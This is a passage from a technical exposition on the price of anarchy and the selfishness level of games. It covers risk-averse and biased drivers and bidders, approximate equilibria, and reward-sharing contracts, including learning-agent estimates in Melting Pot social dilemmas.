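The proof also assumes that all drivers are equally risk-averse. Otherwise we don't know which drivers use the route through B₁, so we can't tell how they would weigh the alternatives. Lianeas and colleagues report that Kleer and Schäfer proved a similar bound for drivers who share an origin, and showed that with several origins and destinations the price of risk aversion can grow exponentially with the number of junctions. The proof doesn't cover correlated delays either, as when bad weather slows many roads at once, because the variance of a route's delay is then no longer the sum of the variances on its roads.

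### Bidders who dislike risk

In routing, the planner ignores the drivers' dislike of risk. For auctions, *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) counts the bidders' dislike of risk as part of their welfare. A risk-neutral bidder who values an item at 1 is indifferent between paying 0.9 for it and having a 10% chance of getting it for free, but a risk-averse bidder prefers the certain purchase.

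Kesselheim and Kodric model a risk-averse bidder's utility as a concave function of the value v minus the payment p. They scale it so that utility is v when the payment is 0, and 0 when the payment is v. Utility is at least v − p for payments between 0 and v. For payments above v, it is at most v − p, so a loss lowers utility at least as much as it would for a risk-neutral bidder. Social welfare is the sum of utilities and payments. Each bidder's utility and payment add up to at most 2v, so the highest possible welfare is at most twice that of risk-neutral bidders.

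An auction is smooth if, whatever the current bids, each bidder has some alternative bid such that

sum of utilities after switching alone ≥ λ·(highest possible welfare) − μ·(sum of current payments).

Every correlated equilibrium then achieves at least a fraction λ/max(1, μ) of the highest possible welfare. The same bound holds for every Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which bidders know their own values but only the probability distribution of the others'.

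Kesselheim and Kodric prove that a smooth auction keeps at least half of this guarantee with risk-averse bidders if the alternative bids never lead to a loss. Each bidder's utility after switching is then at least what a risk-neutral bidder would get, so the left side of the smoothness inequality doesn't fall. The only change on the right side is that the highest possible welfare may double, which halves λ.

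In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and the losers pay nothing, so bidders can't lose money if they bid at most their value. With λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1, the guarantee is 63% of the highest possible welfare for risk-neutral bidders and 32% for risk-averse ones. Second-price auctions also keep a constant guarantee if nobody bids above their value. In *Price of Anarchy for First Price Auction with Risk-Averse Bidders*, Zhuang, Wang and Wang found that if the seller is risk-averse too, first-price auctions of a single item achieve half of the highest possible welfare in the worst case.

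### Why all-pay auctions lose their guarantee

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, including the losers. The guarantee is 50% when bidders are risk-neutral, not far from that of the first-price auction, but there is no guarantee when they are risk-averse, even with only three bidders.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and would win it with probability 0.9 by bidding 4. In an all-pay auction, a risk-neutral bidder expects to gain 0.9·6 − 0.1·4 = 5. If the bidder counts losses twenty times as heavily as gains, the expected utility is 0.9·6 − 0.1·80 = −2.6, so the bidder does better by not bidding. In a first-price auction, the same bid can't lead to a loss, and its expected utility is 5.4.

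Kesselheim and Kodric use this to keep out the bidder who usually has the highest value. Two mildly risk-averse bidders usually have values between 1/2 and 1. Very rarely, they have values as high as a large number M, and then they bid high. A third bidder always has the value ln(M/2)/3 and is extremely averse to losses. Any bid by the third bidder has some chance of losing, so this bidder never takes part. Welfare is then at most 4, while the third bidder's value grows without limit as M increases.

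The value ln(M/2)/3 grows very slowly, however. It exceeds 4 only if M is above about 325,000, and the third bidder then counts losses almost seven trillion times as heavily as gains. Kesselheim and Kodric note that the price of anarchy is bounded if the slopes of the utility functions are bounded. They also cite a result by Gadi Fibich and colleagues for bidders who are all equally risk-averse and bid in the same way, in which case the bidder with the highest value always wins.

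### Bidders who dislike variance

If bidders instead subtract γ times the standard deviation from their expected payoff, with γ between 0 and 1, first-price and all-pay auctions both achieve at least 1/16 of the highest possible welfare.

To see why, let q be the probability that none of the other bids exceeds a quarter of one bidder's value v. If q is at most 3/4, the others' payments alone average at least v/16. If q is higher, the bidder can bid v/4. Even if they pay in every case, their utility is at least

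q·v − v/4 − γ·v·√(q(1−q)),

which is at least (2−√3)/4 ≈ 0.067 of v when q ≥ 3/4 and γ ≤ 1. The standard deviation can't exceed half the value at stake, so a small chance of losing can't outweigh a likely gain, as it did for the third bidder.

Second-price auctions have no guarantee in this model at γ = 1, because some correlated equilibria have zero welfare. Variance-averse players may refuse something that is free. Suppose a player with γ = 1 could get an item worth 7 with probability 1/6 and otherwise an item worth 1. The player subtracts the standard deviation, 2.24, from the mean, 2, so the offer is worth −0.24 to them and they decline it. Kesselheim and Kodric use such an offer to construct a smooth allocation rule that has no payments and an unbounded price of anarchy. The smoothness proof fails because it averages utilities over outcomes, and a standard deviation is not such an average.

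## Bounding welfare when players optimize a distorted version of the game

The results so far use separate proofs for altruistic, spiteful and risk-averse drivers. In *Playing the Wrong Game*, Meir and Parkes treat all three together, along with tolls and mistakes such as not knowing that a road exists. Players again minimize their perceived costs, while the planner adds up the true ones. The biased price of anarchy is the total true cost of the worst equilibrium under perceived costs, divided by the lowest possible total true cost.

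### One inequality for many distortions

Let d(x) be a road's true delay with traffic x, and d̂(x) the delay that drivers perceive. The delay d is (λ, μ)-biased-smooth with respect to d̂ if, for all traffic levels x and y,

x·d(x) + (y−x)·d̂(x) ≤ λ·y·d(y) + μ·x·d(x).

For drivers who perceive delays correctly, the left side is just y·d(x), and the condition becomes ordinary smoothness.

Suppose every driver has the same distortion. Let x be the traffic in their equilibrium and y any other division of the traffic, such as the optimal one. Nobody can lower their perceived cost by changing routes, so

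Σₑ xₑ·d̂ₑ(xₑ) ≤ Σₑ yₑ·d̂ₑ(xₑ).

Adding the difference between the two sides to the true cost C(x) can only raise it. Therefore

C(x) ≤ Σₑ [xₑ·dₑ(xₑ) + (yₑ−xₑ)·d̂ₑ(xₑ)] ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x),

and the biased price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ). Meir and Parkes credit this argument to Vincenzo Bonifaci, Mahyar Salek and Guido Schäfer, who used it for tolls in 2011.

The condition has to link the true and perceived delays, since smoothness of each one separately is not enough. Suppose a narrow road takes 0.02x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it, but drivers perceive 2x, and a wide road always takes an hour. Half of the drivers choose the wide road, and the average trip takes about 30 minutes. If everybody took the narrow road, it would take 72 seconds. The average trip is about 25 times longer than it could be, even though both the true and the perceived delays are linear. If the perceived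 delay stays at 2x, this ratio grows without limit as the true delay on the narrow road approaches zero.

Optimal tolls are the easiest distortion to check. They make drivers perceive a cost of d(x) + x·d′(x), which is the slope of the total delay x·d(x). The left side of the condition is then the value at y of the tangent to the total delay curve at x. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so λ = 1 and μ = 0, which confirms that the equilibrium is optimal.

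If drivers multiply the load by a factor r, they perceive a linear delay ax + b as arx + b. The constant b contributes b·y to both sides, so only the load-dependent part matters. After dividing by a, it requires

r·x·y − (r−1)·x² ≤ λ·y² + μ·x².

Since r·x·y ≤ y² + r²x²/4, the condition holds with λ = 1 and μ = (1−r/2)². Altruism of level α and marginal-cost tolls with sensitivity α produce the same distortion, r = 1+α. The table gives the constants for linear delays when all drivers have the same distortion.

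| What drivers do | λ | μ | Biased price of anarchy at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the load by r, with 0 < r ≤ 2 | 1 | (1−r/2)² | 4/(4r−r²) |
| Multiply the load by r, with r ≥ 2 | r²/(4(r−1)) | 0 | r²/(4(r−1)) |
| Add γ times the variance, which is at most κ times the delay | 1+γκ | 1/4 | 4(1+γκ)/3 |
| Overestimate delays by at most a factor A and underestimate them by at most a factor B | A | 1 − 3/(4B) | 4AB/3 |

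The last row covers any misperception, even if it differs from road to road. *Playing the Wrong Game* swaps the roles of the two factors in its statement, but the product AB is the same. The row for variance is the special case in which drivers only overestimate. Knowing the direction and form of an error gives a much better bound. For example, drivers who multiply every load by 1.5 overestimate delays by at most a factor of 1.5. The last row then gives a bound of 2, while the first row gives 1.07.

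### How much caution is too much

Suppose a narrow road takes 0.75x hours at load x and a wide road always takes one hour. Drivers who multiply the load by r when choosing a road use the narrow one until 0.75·r·x = 1, or all use it if the load never gets that high.

| r | Share on the narrow road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45 min |
| 1.5 | 89% | 42 min 13 s |
| 2 | 67% | 40 min |
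| 3 | 44% | 42 min 13 s |
| 4 | 33% | 45 min |
| 8 | 17% | 51 min 15 s |

The optimum is at r = 2, and beyond r = 4 cautious drivers do worse than drivers who judge the load correctly. The threshold of 4 depends on the network. If the narrow road takes a·x hours, with a between 1/2 and 1, caution makes things worse once r exceeds 1/(1−a), which is 2.5 when a = 0.6. When a = 1, as in Pigou's original example, caution never makes things worse, because drivers who judge the load correctly all take the narrow road and spend an hour each.

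With linear delays, r = 2 restores the optimum on every network, just as full altruism does. Let L be the part of the total delay that depends on the load, Σₑ aₑxₑ², and F the fixed part, Σₑ bₑxₑ. An equilibrium of drivers with factor r minimizes the potential (r/2)·L + F, or equivalently L + (2/r)·F, which equals the social cost L + F when r = 2. At r = 1 drivers give the fixed part twice its weight in the social cost, so they crowd onto roads that are fast when empty. As r rises, this weight falls, so the social cost never increases until r reaches 2 and never decreases after that.

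In *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*, Shreyas Sekar and colleagues prove that when all drivers share the same r, total travel time is never higher than with correct perceptions if r is between 1 and 2, and never lower if r is below 1. For example, if the narrow road takes 1.5x hours, drivers who perceive it correctly put two thirds of the traffic on it and every trip takes an hour, whereas drivers who count only half the load all take it and every trip takes 90 minutes.

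If the factors of different drivers range from r_min to r_max, the price of anarchy on any network with linear delays is at most

4/(4r_min − r_max²),

provided that the denominator is positive. With a common factor below 2, this is the first row of the earlier table. With factors between 1.35 and 1.5 it is 1.27, although Sekar and colleagues print 1.24. The formula punishes differences heavily. At r_max = 1.5 it beats the 4/3 for correct perceptions only if r_min is above about 1.31. It is also too pessimistic for uniform caution above 2. At r = 3 it gives 4/3, while the exact value is 9/8.

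### Why a driver might inflate the load

*Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* models cautious drivers who know the load x only up to a factor r and plan for rx. The model attaches no probabilities to the range from x/r to rx because experiments suggest that people are bad at probabilistic reasoning.

A driver could instead minimize the worst possible regret, the time lost compared with the best alternative. With a narrow road that takes ax hours and a wide one that takes an hour, the worst regret from the narrow road is arx − 1, and from the wide road it is 1 − ax/r. They are equal when

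a·x·(r + 1/r)/2 = 1.

So on two such roads, a regret-minimizing driver acts like one who multiplies the load by (r + 1/r)/2. This factor is smaller than r and reaches the optimal value of 2 only at r = 2+√3, about 3.7. At r = 4, a driver who plans for the worst delay uses a factor of 4, twice the optimal value, while a regret-minimizing driver uses 2.125, which is nearly optimal. Meir and Parkes have no bound for regret-minimizing drivers on larger networks.

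When delays are steeper, less uncertainty is needed to reach the optimum. If all delays have the form axᵖ + b, multiplying the load-dependent delay by p+1 restores the optimum, and Sekar and colleagues show that smaller overestimates never make the equilibrium worse. A driver who overestimates the load by a factor of r multiplies this delay by rᵖ, so with p = 4 the optimum is at r ≈ 1.5. At r = 2, the driver already multiplies the delay by 16 instead of the ideal 5.

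Players who greatly overestimate congestion can still end up close to the optimum. *Playing the Wrong Game* gives an example on Braess's network, where two roads each take x² hours at load x, two always take an hour, and the link between the routes takes no time. Drivers who judge the load correctly all use the link and spend two hours. Drivers who perceive every load as three times its true size avoid the link and spend an hour and a quarter, within 2% of the optimum.

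### Mixed populations, one type at a time

The proof of the bound λ/(1−μ) assumes that all drivers perceive the same delay on each road. If drivers differ, each type has its own equilibrium inequality, which covers only that type's traffic. Meir and Parkes bound each type's cost separately, whatever the other types do, instead of combining these inequalities.

1. Compare type i's perceived cost in the mixed equilibrium with what it would be if everyone were of type i.
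2. The game with only type i is an ordinary congestion game in perceived costs, so the usual smoothness bound applies to it.
3. Convert perceived costs back into true ones. Setting y = 0 in the biased smoothness condition shows that d̂(x) is at least (1−μ)·d(x). A suitable y above x gives a limit in the other direction, which for linear delays is 4λ·d(x).

The comparison in step 1 depends on the network's serial-parallel width w. A minimal cut is a set of roads whose closure would separate the origin from the destination, and in which every road is needed to do so. The width is the largest number of roads that a single route shares with a minimal cut. It is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for Braess's network, where one route passes through both of the roads that slow down with traffic. Type i's perceived cost is never higher than it would be in a game where everyone is of type i and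 there is w times as much traffic.

To see why, suppose it were higher. Then every route used in the game with extra traffic would contain a road that is busier in the mixed game. These roads contain a minimal cut, which carries at least w units of traffic in the game with extra traffic and therefore more than w in the mixed game. But the mixed game has only one unit of traffic, so somebody must use more than w roads of the cut on a single trip, which the definition of w rules out.

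On series-parallel networks with linear delays, the average trip of drivers with correct perceptions therefore takes at most 4/3 times as long as the average trip in the optimum, even if everyone else is trying to delay them. On a network of width w, the bound is 4w/3. For a biased type whose perceived delays are also linear, the bound is (16/3)·w·λ/(1−μ), where λ and μ are that type's own constants. These bounds hold when all drivers share an origin and a destination.

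Summing over the types gives a bound that depends on the average bias. Suppose 1% of the drivers on a series-parallel network multiply every load by 39, while the rest are accurate. If everyone did this, the price of anarchy could reach 10. With 1%, the bound is 0.99·(4/3) + 0.01·(16/3)·10 ≈ 1.85, and with 10% it is about 6.5. The constant 16/3 makes these bounds crude, but they shrink as the biased group gets smaller.

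Outside series-parallel networks, a small group can do much more harm when delays are steep. In Braess's network, suppose each of the two original routes combines a free road with a steep one that takes (2x)ᴹ hours when it carries a fraction x of the traffic. If the traffic splits evenly between these routes, every trip takes an hour. Now suppose 10% of the drivers don't know about the free roads, so they take both steep roads and the link between them. If the other drivers still split evenly, each steep road carries 55% of the traffic, and their trips take 1.1ᴹ hours, which is about 1.5 hours for M = 4 and 117 hours for M = 50.

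For polynomial delays, Meir and Parkes also give a bound that does not depend on the network. Let K = A·B, where A is the largest factor by which any type overestimates a delay and B the largest by which any type underestimates one. If delays and perceived delays have degree p, the biased price of anarchy is at most (p+1)·Kᵖ⁺¹, or 2K² for linear delays. This bound depends only on the most extreme biases, so for the drivers who multiply loads by 39 it is about 3,000, whether they make up 1% of the traffic or all of it.

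*Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* shows that, roughly, a mixture of cautious drivers on parallel roads does no worse than the bound for its worst type. The version published in 2015 claimed this for every network with linear delays, but the authors withdrew the wider claim after Philip Brown pointed out a counterexample.

Meir and Parkes left open whether the method works for atomic games if biased smoothness is proved independently for each type of player. The uniform bound should carry over, as it did for equally altruistic players. Comparing with a population of one type is harder, because its equilibria can have different costs in an atomic game, which leaves no single cost to compare with.

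### Players who are nearly at equilibrium

Approximate equilibria give another way to bound the effect of small misperceptions in atomic games. If a player overestimates costs by at most a factor A and underestimates them by at most a factor B, the strategy they choose has a true cost at most K = A·B times that of the best alternative. The outcome is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the true game with ε = K − 1, even if players' errors differ. For atomic linear congestion games with K < 3, the first section's bound for approximate equilibria becomes 5K/(3−K). If errors stay within a factor of 1.1 in either direction, K is 1.21 and the price of anarchy is at most 3.38, compared with 2.5 for exact play. The bound still depends on the worst error, not the average.

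For nonatomic games, the same reasoning gives a better bound than 2K². George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Paul Spirakis proved that, with linear delays, the total delay at an approximate equilibrium is at most 4(1+ε)/(3−ε) times the optimum for ε ≤ 1 and (1+ε)² times the optimum for ε > 1. If errors are within 10%, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 1.73 for any mixture of drivers on any network, compared with the 2K² bound of 2.93.

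These bounds don't isolate the effect of the errors, because they approach 4/3 rather than 1 as ε shrinks. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, compare approximate equilibria with the exact one on the same network. For polynomial delays of degree p and small ε, the total travel time can change by a fraction of about √(pε) in either direction. With ε = 1%, it can rise by 11% or fall by 9% for linear delays, and it can rise by 24% for degree 4.

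If drivers accept routes about 1% slower than the fastest, travel time can fall by 9%. Suppose a trip has ten stages, each with a narrow road that takes 6x minutes when a fraction x of drivers use it, and a wide road that always takes 6 minutes. In the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road at every stage and spends an hour. Now suppose a navigation app sends a different tenth of the drivers over the wide road at each stage. Each narrow road then carries 90% of the traffic and takes 5.4 minutes, so each trip takes 54.6 minutes. That is 36 seconds longer than the fastest route, which takes 54 minutes, but more than five minutes shorter than the trip in the exact equilibrium.

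The proof splits the saving into a gain and a loss. Drivers on the old routes gain because the busy roads get faster, but moving to the new routes offsets some of that gain. With linear delays, if the gain is a fraction t of the old total, the loss is at least a fraction t² of it. The tolerance limits the loss to a fraction of about ε, so t is at most about √ε.

On series-parallel networks the change is much smaller. If no route has more than h roads, the total travel time falls by at most about hε relative to the exact equilibrium and rises by at most ε, an upper limit that Kleer and Schäfer proved earlier. For drivers who share an origin and a destination on such a network, errors within 10% therefore add at most 21% to the total travel time, whatever the mixture of errors. In Braess's network, by contrast, the total can rise or fall by order √ε, even though no route has more than three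 roads. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, drivers with any fixed tolerance can save almost the whole travel time on some general networks, while on series-parallel networks the total never falls below 1/(1+hε) of its exact-equilibrium value.

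## Computing the least altruism that makes an optimum stable

The bounds so far limit how bad the outcome can be when the players' regard for others is fixed. Someone who can set that regard, for example by paying each member of a team a share of the total result, instead wants to know the least regard that makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, showed how to calculate it for a given game.

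They add t times the social welfare to every player's payoff, so that player i maximizes

pᵢ(s) + t·SW(s),

where pᵢ is the player's own payoff and SW is the sum of all payoffs. A social optimum is an outcome with the highest welfare. The selfishness level of the game is the smallest t ≥ 0 at which some social optimum is a pure Nash equilibrium. Dividing the formula by 1+t gives the altruism model used so far, with α = t/(1+t). A level of 1 therefore corresponds to α = 1/2, and an infinite level means that no α below 1 is enough.

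### From deviations to a number

Suppose the players are at a social optimum s and player i could raise its own payoff by switching to s′ᵢ. The player stays only if t times the resulting loss of welfare is at least as large as the gain. So t must be at least

[pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(s)] / [SW(s) − SW(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)],

which Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor of the deviation. Deviations that don't raise the player's own payoff can be ignored, because they don't raise welfare either. This leaves a short procedure:

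1. Find the social optima.
2. For each one, list the deviations that would raise the deviating player's payoff.
3. Divide each deviator's gain by the loss of welfare.
4. Take the largest result for each optimum. If there are no profitable deviations, it is 0.
5. Choose the optimum with the smallest of these numbers, which is the selfishness level.

The division fails if a player gains by moving from one optimum to another. Welfare doesn't fall, so no value of t can deter the player. Apt and Schäfer call an optimum stable if no player can gain by such a move, and the procedure uses only stable optima.

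By their theorem, the selfishness level is finite exactly when the appeal factors at some stable optimum have a finite upper bound. In a game with finitely many outcomes, a stable optimum is enough, so a finite game with only one optimum always has a finite level. An optimum that is an equilibrium at one value of t is also an equilibrium at every higher value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The optimum is mutual cooperation, with a welfare of 4. A player who defects from it gains 1 and reduces welfare by 1, to 3, so the appeal factor is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The selfishness level is therefore 1, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

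In a public goods game, ten players decide how much of a budget to contribute to a fund, which triples the contributions and divides the result equally. Welfare is highest when everybody contributes everything. A player who holds back 1 loses 0.3 from the fund and so gains 0.7 overall, while the group loses 3 − 1 = 2. The ratio of gain to loss is the same for any amount held back, so the selfishness level is 0.7/2 = 0.35 and α is about 0.26.

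On the α scale, the calculation is even simpler. The loss of welfare is the harm to the other players minus the deviator's gain, so t/(1+t) equals

deviator's gain ÷ harm to the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. In the public goods game, a defector gains 0.7 and lowers the combined payoff of the other nine players by 2.7.

### Values for standard games

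With a multiplier of 3, the level of the public goods game rises from 0.35 for ten players to 0.485 for a hundred, because each player gets back less of their own contribution. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have also found more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher. In a prisoner's dilemma with n players, the level instead falls as the group grows. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2, the level is 1 for two players and 1/17 for ten, since more people benefit from the same sacrifice.

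In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the player who claimed less also gets a bonus of b and the other pays a penalty of b. If both claim 100 and one player switches to 99, that player gains b − 1 and welfare falls from 200 to 198. The level is therefore (b−1)/2, the player's gain divided by the loss in welfare.

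In fair cost-sharing games where each player picks one facility, the level depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest prices. Suppose one player must use a facility priced at 10, and another can share it or use a separate facility priced at 1. The optimum is to share, at a cost of 5 each. The second player would save 4 by leaving but raise the total cost by 1, so the level is 4.

The table gives the values for each game. If a formula is negative, t is 0. For cost-sharing and congestion games, the formulas are upper bounds that some games reach. L is the largest number of facilities or resources that a player can use at once. c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest facility prices, and Δ_max and Δ_min are the highest and lowest costs of a resource for a single user.

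| Game | Selfishness level t | Example | α in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, n players, cost c, benefit b to each other player | c/(b(n−1)−c) | c = 1, b = 2, n = 10 | 0.06 |
| Public goods, n players, multiplier m | (1−m/n)/(m−1) | m = 3, n = 10 | 0.26 |
| Traveller's dilemma, bonus b | (b−1)/2 | b = 2 | 0.33 |
| Fair cost-sharing, one facility each | At most c_max/(2c_min) − 1 | Prices 10 and 1 | 0.8 |
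| Fair cost-sharing, whole-number prices | At most L·c_max/2 − 1 | L = 2, c_max = 10 | 0.9 |
| Linear congestion, whole-number coefficients | At most (L·Δ_max − Δ_min − 1)/2 | L = 2, Δ_max = 2, Δ_min = 1 | 0.5 |

The bounds for cost-sharing and congestion games don't depend on the number of players, while the price of anarchy of cost-sharing games does.

For linear congestion games with fractional coefficients, the level also depends on how close the optimum is to a tie with another outcome. In the two-driver game, suppose the wide road takes 2.9 hours. The optimum puts one driver on each road, for a total of 3.9 hours. The driver on the wide road would save 0.9 hours by switching but delay the other driver by an hour, so α must be at least 0.9, which means t must be at least 9. Selfish drivers both take the narrow road and spend only six minutes more in total. As the wide road's time approaches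 3 hours, the level grows without limit and the loss from selfishness shrinks to zero.

Hoefer and Skopalik studied the related question of how few full altruists are needed to make an optimum an equilibrium. They found an efficient algorithm for congestion games in which each player picks one resource.

### Which games have a finite level

Every finite game with an ordinal potential, a function that rises exactly when a player's move raises that player's payoff, has a finite selfishness level. No player can gain by moving from the social optimum with the highest potential to another optimum, because the move would have to raise the potential further. Enough altruism therefore makes this optimum stable. The result covers all finite congestion games and fair cost-sharing games.

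Weakly acyclic games can have an infinite level. In these games, some sequence of improving moves leads from any outcome to an equilibrium, but other sequences may cycle. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or the edge of a coin. If neither chooses the edge, one wins 1 from the other, depending on whether their choices match. A player who chooses the edge always loses 0.5, and a player who chooses heads or tails against the edge loses 1. Both players choosing the edge is an equilibrium, and improving moves can lead there from any outcome. But welfare is highest, at 0, when neither chooses the edge, and then the loser can always win by switching between heads and tails. The switch leaves welfare at 0, so no amount of altruism makes an optimum stable.

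Games with a continuous range of choices can have an infinite level for a less serious reason. Suppose two herders use shares x and y of a pasture and earn x(1−x−y) and y(1−x−y). Welfare is highest, at 0.25, when they use half the pasture in total. If each uses a quarter, a herder who takes 0.01 more gains 0.0024 and reduces welfare by 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. Taking 0.001 more gives a factor of 249. Near the optimum, the gain shrinks in proportion to the extra share, but the loss shrinks in proportion to the square of the extra share, so the factor has no upper limit.

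The herders do well even when they are far from fully altruistic. At altruism level α, they have an equilibrium in which each uses 1/(3+α) of the pasture. Welfare in this equilibrium is 89% of the maximum when they are selfish, 98% at α = 1/2 and 99.9% at α = 0.9. The game's selfishness level is still infinite because its definition requires an equilibrium to be exactly optimal. Apt and Schäfer also find infinite levels for standard models of firms that compete on quantity or on price.

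### Bad equilibria can remain

A finite level guarantees that some optimum is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may not be optimal. Apt and Schäfer illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. The game's level is 0, but both choosing B is also an equilibrium for every t, because neither player can change anyone's payoff by switching alone. They considered defining the level as the smallest t at which every equilibrium is optimal, but found that this is often infinite.

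In the traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 2, selfish players both claim 2, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 50. At α = 1/3, every pair of equal claims becomes an equilibrium, because a player who claims one less than the other gains 1 and costs the other 3, while a player who claims more loses 2 and gives the other 2. Both claiming 100 is then an equilibrium, so the price of stability falls to 1. Both claiming 2 remains an equilibrium even at full altruism, so the price of anarchy stays at 50.

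Altruism can also add bad equilibria. The circular game with delays of 1.5x on the h resources has a selfishness level of 0, but at α = 1/2 it gains the equilibrium whose social cost is 2.8 times the optimum.

The selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy and the price of stability. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so both prices are 2. Reducing the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 0.02 raises both prices to 100 but leaves the level at 1, because the level depends only on the optimum and the deviations from it. If we instead reduce the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 2.01, the level falls to about 0.005 and both prices stay at 2. Apt and Schäfer use this construction to show that any positive level can occur together with any price of stability above 1.

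In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) worked out when the calculated level is enough to remove mutual defection in two-player dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone cooperator gets nothing, it is enough if the payoff for mutual defection is at most what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In our example, both numbers are 1. If mutual defection had a payoff of 1.6, the level would still be 1, but at α = 1/2 a defector facing another defector would perceive a payoff of 2.4, and switching to cooperation would lower it to 1.5. The game would then be a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

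### The least reward transfer that resolves a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set a stricter goal, which rules out bad equilibria. They consider a social dilemma resolved only if cooperation is dominant, that is, each player's best choice whatever the others do. To achieve this, the players sign a contract before the game under which each keeps a share q of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest q that resolves the dilemma is called the symmetrical self-interest level.

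In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Under the contract, defecting is worth q to the player and cooperating is worth 3(1−q), so cooperation is dominant if q is below 3/4. With n players, the contract makes each player weigh every other player's reward at

α = (1−q)/((n−1)q).

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, q = 3/4 corresponds to α = 1/3, the gain from defecting divided by the harm it causes. In the ten-player public goods game, q = 0.3 corresponds to α ≈ 0.26. This altruism level is lower, but each player has to give away 70% of its reward because there are nine others to care about.

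The two measures differ when a player gains by defecting only against another defector. In the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues use, each player gets 4 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who cooperates against a defector loses 1 and raises the other's payoff by 2, so making cooperation dominant requires α = 1/2, or q = 2/3.

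Players can often keep more of their payoffs if they choose whom to pay. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either defect and earn 1 or cooperate and give 3 to the next player. If players share equally with everyone else, each can keep at most 3/5 of their payoff while cooperation stays stable. If they all instead pay only the player whose cooperation benefits them, each can keep 3/4. With ten players, the limits are 1/4 with equal sharing and 3/4 with targeted payments. Targeted payments don't raise the limit when every player affects all the others equally.

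Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of payments with a linear program that maximizes the smallest share any player keeps. For n players, the program has one condition for each player and each combination of the others' choices, a total of n·2ⁿ⁻¹. Solving it on a laptop took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen.

The contract requires a currency that all players value equally and some way to enforce the payments. Players may also refuse to sign. In chicken, where the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to pay for that cooperation.

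These calculations all measure welfare by the sum of payoffs. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for cooperation when altruistic agents value the logarithms of payoffs, which gives more weight to gains for those who have little.

### Estimating the level with learning agents

Many dilemmas have no payoff table from which to calculate a selfishness level. In a Markov game, players act over many steps, and their actions change the state. Roesch and colleagues define the selfishness level of a two-player Markov game as the highest level in any state where the players face a dilemma. They found this too complex to calculate for the larger environments in their experiments, so they set t by hand.

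In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate, by training agents, the share that players can keep. They use three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples. The apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch, and not at all once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms, some of which reward the other agents.

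The method starts from selfish agents and shares more and more of their rewards:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the environment is full. Each agent learns separately and receives only its own reward.
2. Reduce the share q that each agent keeps in steps, and continue training at each step for 9,000 episodes. Repeat everything with five random seeds.
3. Find the value of q with the highest average total reward.
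4. Choose the largest q whose total is not significantly lower, using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder, so if they learn to cooperate at some q, a group of agents is unlikely to stay in a selfish equilibrium at that q.

In Commons Harvest, the total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the estimated level is between 29% and 33%. With seven agents, keeping 29% corresponds to α = 0.4. In Clean Up, the total rose from 4,173 at 29% to 4,613 at 25%, so the estimate is between 25% and 29%, and keeping 25% corresponds to α = 0.5. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards.

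The Clean Up estimate depends on the significance threshold. The total at 29% had a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, the estimate would be between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. They also note that longer training or more seeds could change the results.

Sharing rewards didn't help in Externality Mushrooms, because it isn't a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even selfish agents do better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. Agents trained with all five players from the start didn't discover this, and their low rewards could easily have been mistaken for the result of a conflict of interest.

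The estimates reflect what this learning algorithm achieves, which may fall short of the true optimum. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more than all seven did together, even when the seven shared their rewards. The estimates also depend on how the agents start. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only trained alone, the agents learned to cooperate, though more slowly, even while keeping slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level. The estimate is therefore closer to the sharing needed to escape a selfish equilibrium than to the least sharing that can sustain cooperation.

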